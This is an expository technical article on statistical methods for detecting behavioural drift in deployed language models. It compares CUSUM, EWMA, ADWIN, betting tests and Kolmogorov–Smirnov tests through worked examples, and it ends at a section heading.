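# Mean-shift and distribution-shift detectors for monitoring behavioural drift in deployed language models

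## What a drift monitor measures, and the ways a signal can change

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed language model responds, whatever the cause. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a request. Its operators, the organisations that run it inside a product, can rarely read more than a small fraction of what it writes, so they reduce each response to a number called the *signal*. The signal might be the response's length, a flag for whether the model refused, or a grade from a judge, which is a second language model that scores the first one's responses. A drift monitor records the signal over time and raises an alarm when recent values differ from earlier, normal ones by more than chance would explain.

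The method comes from factory quality control. Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to separate the ordinary variation of a manufacturing process from variation with a cause worth looking for. His approach needs only a stream of numbers, so it can be applied to text once each response is converted to a number. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) explicitly treats deployment as a problem of statistical process control.

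### Why operators watch output statistics

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, found that most performance monitoring in machine learning uses measures such as accuracy, which need a ground-truth label (the known correct answer) for each prediction. For a deployed language model, those labels arrive late or never, because nobody can write them before the requests come in and many requests have no single correct reply. People can grade responses afterwards, but only a few of them. In the recommendation service that *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes, human raters label about 300 generated explanations a week, and only an LLM judge evaluates the rest.

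In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 publicly documented production failures and counted 53 per cent as silent, meaning that an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review revealed them weeks to months later. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the sample is small and excludes failures that nobody noticed.

The model can also change without the operator's knowledge. Many operators rent a model that runs on a provider's computers and send it requests through an interface called an API. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under unchanged names. Żatuchin (2026) notes in *The Dice Roll Method* that even when the version number is fixed, a provider can still alter batching, routing, safety layers or quantisation (the precision at which it stores the model's parameters). In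 an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent between its March and June 2023 versions, while its average reply shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two sets of tests of ChatGPT-5, run through the API two months apart. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive; by October the balance had reversed. Outsiders cannot easily establish how often such changes happen. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 API endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They had no ground truth to check these against. None of the providers they contacted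 confirmed a particular change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly.

Language models need monitoring after release even if they were tested beforehand. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled conditions, whereas in real use the inputs keep changing and the same input can produce different outputs. They list drift detection among the open challenges.

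### The usual signals

The common signals differ in the values they can take and in how those values spread out.

| Signal | Possible values | Typical shape |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal flag | 0 or 1 | Two spikes, usually with most responses at 0 |
| Judge score | A few ordered grades | A handful of spikes |
| Response length | Whole numbers of tokens or characters | Many short responses and a long right tail |
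| Safety-classifier score | 0 to 1 | A pile near zero and a few high values |
| Token log-probability | Zero or below | For a fixed prompt, a narrow band around an average |
| Text embedding | A vector of many numbers | A cloud of points in many dimensions |

The refusal flag is the simplest of these, because the share of refusals describes its distribution completely. Judge scores are nearly as simple, since they take only a few values. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used a 0-to-4 scale for assistant responses and a seven-point scale for summaries. Kaplan used one scorer with seven grades and another that only labels an answer aligned or misaligned. A safety classifier estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. Ordinary traffic is mostly harmless, so nearly all of the classifier's scores are close to zero.

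Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Length Prediction* that repeating one prompt, with the model and its settings held fixed, produces a heavy-tailed spread of response lengths. Lengths vary in a similar way across different requests. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined billions of requests to Alibaba Cloud's model service and found that exponential distributions, in which longer outputs become steadily rarer, fit the output lengths of language models very well, with one clear exception.

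A token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token (a word or part of one) at a given step. Chauvin and colleagues plotted these values for GPT-4.1 over two weeks, always using the single letter "x" as the prompt. The values still fluctuated around their averages, in part because other requests in the same batch affect the computation. Many operators cannot use this signal. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

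An embedding represents a text's content as a vector, so similar texts have similar vectors. Many detectors need a single number, which can be the distance between embeddings. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring models that choose among options, measures how far each input's embedding is from its nearest neighbours in a pool of normal inputs.

### The statistical vocabulary

Kaplan describes the problem that the statistics have to solve. Suppose a study finds that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. Two runs of an unchanged model would also give somewhat different rates, because the model's answers vary and judges make mistakes. The rise is little evidence of a change until we know how much the rate usually varies between such runs.

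The *distribution* of a signal describes which values occur and how often. For a judge that grades responses from 0 to 4, it is the percentage of responses that receive each of the five grades. The *mean* is the average; if the model refuses 3 requests in 100, the refusal flag has a mean of 0.03. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the signal's own units. Grades of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 4, 0, 4 both have a mean of 2, but their variances are 0 and 4.

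A *quantile* is the value below which a stated share of the signal falls. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports a median (the 50 per cent quantile) of 252 output tokens per step for Claude and a 90 per cent quantile under 1,700. The *tail* is the rare, extreme part of the distribution. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) drew 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the responses made up 35.7 per cent of the total length, and the 99 per cent quantile was on average 10.77 times the median. When the tail is this long, a few responses can move the mean on their own.

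A detector needs something to compare with. The *baseline sample* holds signal values from a period in which the operator takes behaviour to be normal, say 5,000 judge scores from the fortnight after a release that passed review. The *window* is the most recent stretch of values; one of the tests in *SHIFT-JEV* uses the latest 50 decisions. From the data the detector computes a statistic, a number that grows with the evidence of change, and it raises an alarm when the statistic passes the *threshold*. In Xie's notation, with signal values $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$, a statistic $W_t$ and a threshold $b$, the alarm comes at

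$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\},$$

the first response at which the statistic exceeds the threshold. Chauvin and colleagues chose a very cautious rule: among other conditions, the statistic had to exceed its own recent average by 12 standard deviations.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of unchanged streams, over a stated length, on which the detector raises an alarm. *SHIFT-JEV* sets its thresholds by simulation to keep that share at or below 5 per cent. The *average run length* also describes false alarms, as the mean number of observations before one occurs. On a Shewhart chart with limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, a value from a normal distribution (the bell curve) falls outside by chance 0.27 per cent of the time, which gives an average run length of about 370. A product that serves 10,000 responses a day and plots every one would therefore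 see about 27 false alarms daily. Over a stream of only 1,000 independent responses, the same chart would have a false-alarm rate of about 93 per cent, so a false-alarm rate means little without a stream length.

*Power* is the share of changed streams on which the detector raises an alarm. In one of Li's simulations, a monitor detected a drop in response quality in 41 of 60 streams, a power of 68 per cent. *Detection delay* is the number of responses between the change and the alarm. In another of Li's runs, the judge switched to a stricter prompt at position 300 and the alarm came at position 735, a delay of 435. For a given detector, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers power and lengthens the delay.

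### Three sources of a moving signal

A signal can move because the requests changed, because the model or its surrounding software changed, or because the judge changed.

Changes in requests alone can shift a monitored signal substantially. On Alibaba's service, Xiang and colleagues found that the average output length of a single workload differed by a factor of up to 1.46 between periods of the same day. In another workload, outputs became 18 per cent shorter from midnight to afternoon, while inputs became 13 per cent longer. They attribute much of this variation to a few large clients whose request rates rise and fall, and describe most other clients as stable.

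Changes on the model's side often come from the software and infrastructure around the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes intermittently worse responses from its Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a later round of complaints to three changes in the company's coding tool and related products, and reports that the API was unaffected. According to LeadDev, one of the three was a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls. It measurably reduced coding quality, and Anthropic reverted it after four days. A length signal would probably have registered this change at once. The others might have been harder to see in a company-wide average because, as InfoQ's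 *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains, each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. The share of responses that a change affects is its *contamination rate*.

Changing the judge can move the signal even when the responses stay the same. Li rescored about 1,500 assistant responses after two real changes to the judge, on scales from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average on four of five criteria by 0.022 to 0.072 and barely changed the fifth, correctness. A stricter scoring prompt for the original judge lowered four of the five averages by 0.043 to 0.152.

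The boundaries between sources of change are not always clear. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" even when the judge model has not changed and its agreement with human raters declines because the requests have changed. Telling a change in the judge from a change in the requests takes extra measurements, such as having the judge re-score a fixed set of responses.

### A running example with four changes

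An artificial signal lets us compare detectors on equal terms. We standardise a judge score by subtracting the baseline mean and dividing by the baseline standard deviation, so that scores under normal behaviour have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If raw baseline scores averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 5, a raw score of 75 becomes −1 and a raw score of 50 becomes −6. We also assume that the scores are roughly normally distributed, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Real scores with five or seven grades fit this assumption less well, but an average over several criteria comes closer.

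- Case 1: every score falls by 0.3. A slightly stricter judge could produce this, and so could a slightly worse model.
- Case 2: the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises to 1.5. The model has become erratic, with more very good responses and more very bad ones.
- Case 3: 4 per cent of scores cluster around −6, with a standard deviation of 1 within the cluster, and the rest stay as they were. A bug that ruins one response in 25 would look like this.
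- Case 4: the same 4 per cent collapse, but the other 96 per cent rise by 0.25. The gain (0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24) cancels the loss (0.04 × 6 = 0.24), so the mean stays at 0. An update might do this if it helps most users a little and fails a few completely.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of scores below −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Case 1 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Case 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.3% |
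| Case 3 | −0.24 | 1.54 | 4.1% |
| Case 4 | 0 | 1.58 | 4.0% |

Case 3 lowers the mean almost as much as Case 1 does, although 24 responses in 25 are as good as before.

A *mean-shift detector* uses a statistic that depends on the signal's average. For example, the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up deviations from the baseline average. A *distribution-shift detector* compares the whole distribution of recent values with the baseline sample, for example by computing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between them. It can respond to any difference between the two, including differences in spread and tail shape.

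## How detectors that follow the mean work

One response provides little information about a signal's mean, so every mean-shift detector combines values from many responses. The algorithms differ mainly in how much weight they give older responses. In the formulas below, $z_t$ is the standardised signal value of response $t$.

### The Shewhart chart and EWMA

The Shewhart chart cuts the stream into windows of $n$ responses and compares each window's average with fixed limits. The average of $n$ independent values has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the usual rule is to raise an alarm when

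$$|\bar z| > \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The choice of $n$ strongly affects how long a small shift takes to detect. In Case 1, where every score falls by 0.3, windows of five responses have limits at ±1.34. An average centred on −0.3 crosses the lower limit only about 1 per cent of the time, so the alarm takes about 500 responses on average. Windows of 100 have limits at ±0.3, so half of the averages fall outside them and the alarm takes about 200 responses on average.

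The chart evaluates each window alone. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 paper on medical AI, lists this as the chart's main limitation. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example with ten windows of five values from a normal baseline, followed by ten windows whose mean is 0.2 higher. No window average crosses a limit, although the later averages are visibly higher as a group.

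The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps some of the past. At each response it mixes the new value with the previous average:

$$E_t = r z_t + (1-r)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0.$$

The weight $r$ lies between 0 and 1. With $r = 0.2$ the newest value has weight 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the next 0.128, and so on. The alarm comes when

$$|E_t| > L\sqrt{\frac{r}{2-r}\left[1-(1-r)^{2t}\right]},$$

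where the square root is the standard deviation of $E_t$ under normal behaviour and $L$ sets how many of those standard deviations the operator tolerates. Setting $r = 1$ turns EWMA back into a Shewhart chart of single values.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies several control charts to the same 15 numbers. The first seven come from the baseline and the last eight from a process whose mean has risen by about 1.3 standard deviations. No value crosses the three-standard-deviation limits. EWMA with $r = 0.2$ and $L = 2.938$ raises an alarm at the tenth value, and CUSUM at the twelfth.

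### CUSUM, with ten values from Case 1

CUSUM starts from the running total of deviations from the baseline mean. After a shift, that total grows steadily in one direction. Even without a shift, though, it wanders further and further from zero, so no fixed limit would suit it. Bourazas explains the two corrections that make it usable. The chart subtracts an allowance $k$ at every step, which pulls the sum down while behaviour is normal, and it resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative. One sum watches for rises and another for falls:

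$$U_t = \max(0,\; U_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad D_t = \max(0,\; D_{t-1} - z_t - k).$$

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds the limit $h$. The best allowance $k$ is half the shift that the operator wants to catch. The common default of $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation, but Case 1 needs $k = 0.15$.

Here are ten illustrative scores from Case 1, chosen to average exactly −0.3. The two right-hand columns show the sum for falls, $D_t$, under each allowance.

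| Response | Score $z_t$ | $D_t$ with $k = 0.5$ | $D_t$ with $k = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 1.65 |
| 6 | −1.5 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.55 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 10 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.50 |

In the third row, with $k = 0.5$, the previous sum is 0. The score of −1.8 adds 1.8 and the allowance subtracts 0.5, which leaves 1.3. At the seventh response, a good score of 1.3 would bring the sum to 1.4 − 1.3 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the sum resets to zero.

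With $k = 0.5$ the sum ends where it began. The average step in Case 1 is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the sum keeps falling back even though the scores have dropped, and only a chance run of low scores can raise it to the alarm limit. With $k = 0.15$ the average step is +0.15, so the sum climbs. Ten responses are too few for an alarm under either setting. When an alarm comes, the first response after the sum was last at zero is an estimate of when the change began.

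### False alarms and delays for k = 0.5 and h = 5

JMP, a maker of statistics software, publishes average run lengths for these default settings and for a Shewhart chart of single values. The row for no shift gives the average number of responses before a false alarm, and the other rows give the average detection delay.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
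| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly. EWMA with the settings above behaves almost identically to CUSUM. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports average run lengths for EWMA of 465 with no shift, 40 with a shift of half a standard deviation and 10.4 with a shift of one standard deviation.

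Case 1 lies between two rows. For values in between, Bourazas gives an approximation due to the statistician David Siegmund. For a one-sided chart with no shift, the average run length is roughly

$$\frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2},$$

and a shift of size $\delta$ in the chart's direction has the same effect as replacing $k$ with $k - \delta$. With $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ and $\delta = 0.3$ this comes to about 104 responses, or 103 once the chart for rises is included. A chart with $k = 0.15$ needs a limit of about 11.7 to keep the same interval between false alarms, and its delay for Case 1 is about 64.

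A false alarm every 465 responses would be intolerable for most products. Raising $h$ lengthens the interval between false alarms exponentially, while the delay for a shift larger than $k$ grows only in proportion to $h$. By the same formula, raising $h$ from 5 to about 10.3 lengthens the interval from 465 responses to 100,000, while the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift roughly doubles, from 10 to 21. The shift in Case 1 is smaller than the default allowance, so its delay also grows exponentially, to about 1,200 responses. With $k = 0.15$ and a limit near 29, which gives the same interval of 100,000, the delay is about 180. An operator who cares about small shifts should therefore choose $k$ rather than accept the default.

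### What the optimality results establish

Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 and proposed evaluating it by its average run length, calculated separately for good and bad behaviour. He did not prove that the chart was the best possible.

Gary Lorden gave the question a precise form in 1971. Suppose the change comes at response $\nu$ and the alarm at $\tau$. Lorden's criterion takes the average delay under the least favourable change time and the least favourable data before it,

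$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\!\left[(\tau-\nu+1)^+ \mid z_1,\ldots,z_{\nu-1}\right],$$

and asks for the rule that makes this as small as possible while keeping the average time to a false alarm at $\gamma$ or more. (For CUSUM the least favourable past is one that leaves the sum at zero, which is also where the published run lengths start.) He showed that for large $\gamma$ no rule can do better than a delay of about

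$$\frac{\log \gamma}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_1\,\|\,f_0)},$$

and that CUSUM approaches this bound. Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the signal's distributions before and after the change, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per response that the change has happened. For a normal signal that shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations it equals $\delta^2/2$, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay. The bound describes a limit and is a poor planning tool for small shifts. At $\gamma = 465$ it gives 136 responses for Case 1, more than twice the delay that Siegmund's formula gives for a well-chosen CUSUM.

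According to *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly, even when $\gamma$ is not large. His proof assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed before the change and again after it. Ya'acov Ritov later found another proof, which *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) uses.

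The theorem concerns a CUSUM that adds up the exact log-likelihood ratio, and *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) stresses that the guarantee does not carry over to substitutes for it. The general form is

$$G_t = \max\!\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)}\right),$$

which requires both distributions to be known. The operator of a language model can estimate $f_0$ from a baseline sample, but usually has only a guess at $f_1$. Independence can also fail. In an example that Bourazas gives, a chart designed for a false alarm every 200 values has one every 38 when each value's deviation carries over by half into the next.

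The general form also shows when CUSUM is a mean-shift detector. Suppose the signal is normal with standard deviation 1 and its mean moves from 0 to $\delta$. Then

$$\log\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = -\frac{(z-\delta)^2}{2} + \frac{z^2}{2} = \delta z - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

The squared terms cancel, leaving an expression linear in $z$. Up to a scale factor, adding up these ratios is the same as adding up the values after subtracting an allowance of $\delta/2$ from each, which gives the rule for $k$. For Case 1, $\delta = -0.3$ and each score contributes $0.3(-z - 0.15)$, so the chart is $D_t$ with $k = 0.15$, scaled by 0.3. Over any stretch without a reset, it depends only on the average and number of the scores. If $f_1$ had a different spread from $f_0$, the squares would not cancel, and the resulting CUSUM would respond to spread as well. The standard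 chart is therefore the best possible detector for one kind of change, and the theorem does not cover its performance on others.

### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN: no fixed baseline

The charts so far need a baseline mean. The Page–Hinkley test replaces it with the average of everything seen since monitoring began, $\bar z_t$. To look for a fall, it computes

$$P_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(\bar z_i - z_i - k)$$

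and raises an alarm when $P_t - \min_{0 \le s\le t}P_s > h$, with $P_0 = 0$. Subtracting the lowest point so far has the same effect as resetting to zero, so this is CUSUM with a moving reference. The convenience has a price, because responses after the change enter the reference too. If scores fall by 0.3 after 1,000 normal responses, then 1,000 responses later the running average has itself fallen by 0.15, and each new response counts for half as much evidence as it did at first.

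ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, was the answer of Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, to the problem of choosing a window length in advance. The window grows with each response. After each one, the algorithm considers ways of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, it reports a change and drops the older part. For a signal between 0 and 1, the threshold is

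$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma^2\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the values in the window and $\delta'$ is the permitted error rate divided by the window's length, to allow for the many possible splits.

This conservatism makes ADWIN slow to detect small shifts. Suppose a judge's scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that the shift in Case 1 is 0.06. With a permitted error rate of 5 per cent and 500 responses on each side of the change, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.087, and ADWIN misses the shift. With 1,000 on each side, $\varepsilon$ falls to about 0.058, just under the shift. ADWIN also discards its old reference after every cut, so it can detect that behaviour has changed but not whether it has returned to what the operator originally approved.

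The variance term is easy to leave out when coding the detector. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested five detectors on quality signals from long conversations and found that his ADWIN never raised an alarm because the implementation omitted that term. Correcting the error did not change his conclusions, but on a dashboard, a detector that raises no alarms because of a bug looks the same as one that has found no shift. Testing the detector on an artificial shift before release would expose the fault.

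### The betting test

A betting test treats monitoring as a series of wagers against the claim that the mean has not changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each response:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t(x_t - \mu_0)\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the raw signal, $\mu_0$ is its baseline mean and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. The signal must be bounded. The bet may depend only on earlier responses and must be small enough that wealth cannot become negative. The detector raises an alarm when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$.

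If a refusal flag has a baseline rate of 3 per cent and the bet is constant at 2.4, each refusal multiplies wealth by about 3.33 and each other response multiplies it by about 0.93. At the baseline rate these factors average exactly 1, so the bet is fair, and wealth tends to shrink between chance clusters of refusals. If refusals rise to 10 per cent, the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.053 per response on average, and wealth reaches 20 after roughly 57 responses.

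The average factor is $1 + \lambda_t(\mu - \mu_0)$, where $\mu$ is the current mean, so only a change in the mean can make the game favourable. This makes the method a mean-shift detector. The cap on false alarms holds only if $\mu_0$ is the true baseline mean. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that his evaluation estimated $\mu_0$ as the average of 500 stored scores. An error in that estimate gives the bettor a small advantage on every response, even when nothing has changed.

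### How many responses Case 1 needs

A plain test of the mean gives a useful yardstick. The operator collects $n$ new scores, averages them and compares the average with the baseline mean of 0. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level calls the difference significant when

$$|\bar z| > \frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}.$$

In Case 1 the average is expected to be −0.3. It reaches the critical value when $0.3 = 1.96/\sqrt n$, so

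$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 42.7,$$

or 43 responses. At that size the test detects the change only half the time, since the observed average is as likely to land short of the critical value as beyond it. For a power of 80 per cent, 1.96 becomes 1.96 + 0.84 and the requirement rises to 88 responses. For 90 per cent it is 117.

These figures apply when the baseline mean is known almost exactly, and a baseline sample of 5,000 scores comes close to that. If the baseline sample is only as large as the new one, every figure doubles. The figures also apply only to a single test on a sample whose size is fixed in advance. A monitor that repeats the test after each response risks a false alarm each time, so it needs a stricter threshold and more data.

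### Why a refusal flag is a special case

A refusal flag is binary, so the refusal rate $p$ determines its whole distribution, including its mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Two flags with the same mean therefore have the same spread and tails. The KS distance between a flag with rate $p_0$ and one with rate $p_1$ is exactly $|p_1 - p_0|$, the absolute difference between their means. For a single refusal flag, a distribution-shift detector therefore has no more information to use than a simpler mean-shift detector and offers no advantage.

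The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion without any assumption of normality. For a flag it is

$$\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = x\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0},$$

which is again linear in $x$. The optimal CUSUM for a refusal rate that doubles from 3 to 6 per cent has an allowance of about 0.043. Each refusal adds 0.957 to the sum, and about 22 ordinary replies in a row cancel it. The argument stops at a single flag. Two flags, say for refusals and for apologies, can each keep their own rates while starting to occur together, and a judge score with five grades can change shape around the same average.

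Flags are simple but not cheap to monitor. Şenol derived the smallest drop in a success rate that a test on a window average can detect. If the rate falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the drop must be at least

$$\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses in the window, $\alpha$ the false-alarm probability, $\beta$ the desired power and $z_q$ the $q$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. From a starting accuracy of 80 per cent, with $\alpha$ at 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent, a window of 20 answers can reveal a drop of about 24 percentage points. Pooling the same 20 turns across 18 conversations brings this down to 5 points. Allowing for 67 successive looks at the data raises the two figures to 38 and 9.

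His experiments support this. He ran a CUSUM on a 20-turn average of the correctness flag in 100-turn conversations with planned changes in difficulty. Within 33 turns it detected 6 of 18 changes for one model and 1 of 18 for another. The design contributed to the misses, because the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes began at turn 34. When he pooled six conversations at a time, CUSUM detected all three kinds of planned change in both models. However, he could not establish the false-alarm rate because he had only two unchanged groups per model, and one of the four raised an alarm.

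### Alarms from extra spread and heavy tails

An increase in spread can set off a mean chart even when the mean has not changed. Bourazas considers a one-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3.502$, which gives a false alarm every 200 values on average. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, the average run length drops to about 15. Much of this drop occurs because the sum resets to zero whenever it would go negative, so a very high value adds its full amount, while a very low one can only remove what has already accumulated.

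CUSUM is an unreliable detector of changes in spread because its performance depends on settings chosen to detect shifts in the mean. By Siegmund's formula, raising $h$ to 10 to reduce false alarms increases the delay for a doubled spread almost tenfold, to about 140 responses. For a mean shift of one standard deviation, the same change increases the delay from 7 to 20. On a Shewhart chart, a doubled spread puts about 13 per cent of window averages outside the limits whatever the window size. Larger windows therefore only lengthen the wait for an alarm, whereas they make detection of a mean shift nearly certain. If the spread halves, CUSUM raises alarms even less often than before the change, with an average run length in the millions. When a change in spread does trigger an alarm, the operator will look for a rise or fall in quality that never happened.

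Heavy tails cause false alarms. The run-length tables assume a normal signal, for which a value 5.5 standard deviations above the mean is practically impossible. Response lengths are closer to exponential, and an exponential signal exceeds that level about once in 665 responses. One such response takes a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ from zero past its limit. Long responses also inflate the baseline standard deviation, so a change that noticeably shortens most replies may be only a small fraction of it and take far longer to detect.

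## How detectors that compare whole distributions work

A mean chart sometimes raises an alarm when a signal's spread changes, but only as a side effect. Distribution-shift detectors test for such changes directly. They use different measures of the difference between recent values and the baseline sample, and the measure determines which changes they detect quickly.

### The sliding-window KS test

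The KS test works with cumulative curves. The height of a cumulative curve at $x$ is the share of responses with a value of $x$ or less. If $F_w$ is the curve for the window and $F_0$ the curve for the baseline, the KS distance is the largest vertical gap between them:

$$D = \max_x |F_w(x) - F_0(x)|.$$

To compute it, the detector sorts the $n$ values in the window and builds a step function that rises by $1/n$ at each value. It then measures the gap between this function and the baseline curve on both sides of every step and keeps the largest gap.

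Here are the ten Case 1 scores from the CUSUM example, now sorted, with the standard normal curve as a fully known baseline.

| Score | Share of window at or below | Share of baseline at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| −1.1 | 0.3 | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.212 | 0.188 |
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.155 |
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.382 | **0.218** |
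| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.618 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.726 | 0.074 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.758 | 0.142 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.097 |

The largest gap is 0.218, at a score of −0.3. The gaps just before each step are all smaller. For ten values, the critical value at the 5 per cent level is about 0.41, so the difference is not significant. In a monitor, each new response replaces the oldest one in the window, and the detector repeats the calculation.

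KS uses only the order of the values, so replacing every response length with its logarithm does not change the distance. If the values are independent and the signal is continuous, the critical value does not depend on the shape of the baseline either. The long replies that cause false alarms on a CUSUM chart are therefore not a special problem for KS.

Safety-classifier scores pile up near zero, which produces ties, and Leong found that his first implementation handled ties wrongly. At a group of tied scores, it took the height of one curve before the step and the height of the other after it, which inflated the gap between them. Correcting the error changed the alarm time in 92 of 800 runs, though the averages barely changed. A simple check is to give the detector the same sample as both window and baseline, which must produce a distance of exactly zero.

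### How many responses KS needs for Case 1

In Case 1 the whole bell curve moves down by 0.3. The gap between the two cumulative curves is widest halfway between the old and new means, at −0.15:

$$D = \Phi(0.15) - \Phi(-0.15) \approx 0.12,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. With a fully known baseline, the critical value of a single KS test at the 5 per cent level is about $1.36/\sqrt n$. The true gap equals it when

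$$n = \left(\frac{1.36}{0.12}\right)^2 \approx 130.$$

The KS test needs about one and a half times as much data as a test of the mean when the only change is a shift in a normal signal's mean. At 130 responses the KS test detects Case 1 roughly 80 per cent of the time, and the mean test needs 88 responses for the same power. The earlier calculation gave 43 for the mean test, a threefold difference that overstates how much more data the KS test needs. The KS test uses the largest gap anywhere on the curve, and chance usually makes this larger than the true gap at −0.15.

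A smaller baseline sample means the detector needs a larger window. With $m$ baseline values and a window of $n$, the critical value grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + n/m}$. The increase is negligible for a baseline of 5,000, but the required window doubles if the baseline is only as large as the window. Repeated testing raises the critical value further. In one of Leong's comparisons, the alarm threshold for a window of 100 was 0.292 with 100 baseline scores and 0.187 with 500, compared with standard single-test values of 0.19 and 0.15.

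On a normal signal, a gap of 0.292 corresponds to a mean shift of 0.75 standard deviations, and a gap of 0.187 to a shift of 0.47. The shift in Case 1 is smaller than both. However long it lasts, only a chance fluctuation would raise an alarm, because a sliding window drops old observations as fast as it adds new ones. An operator who wants to catch such a shift with KS needs a longer window.

### Differences in the tails

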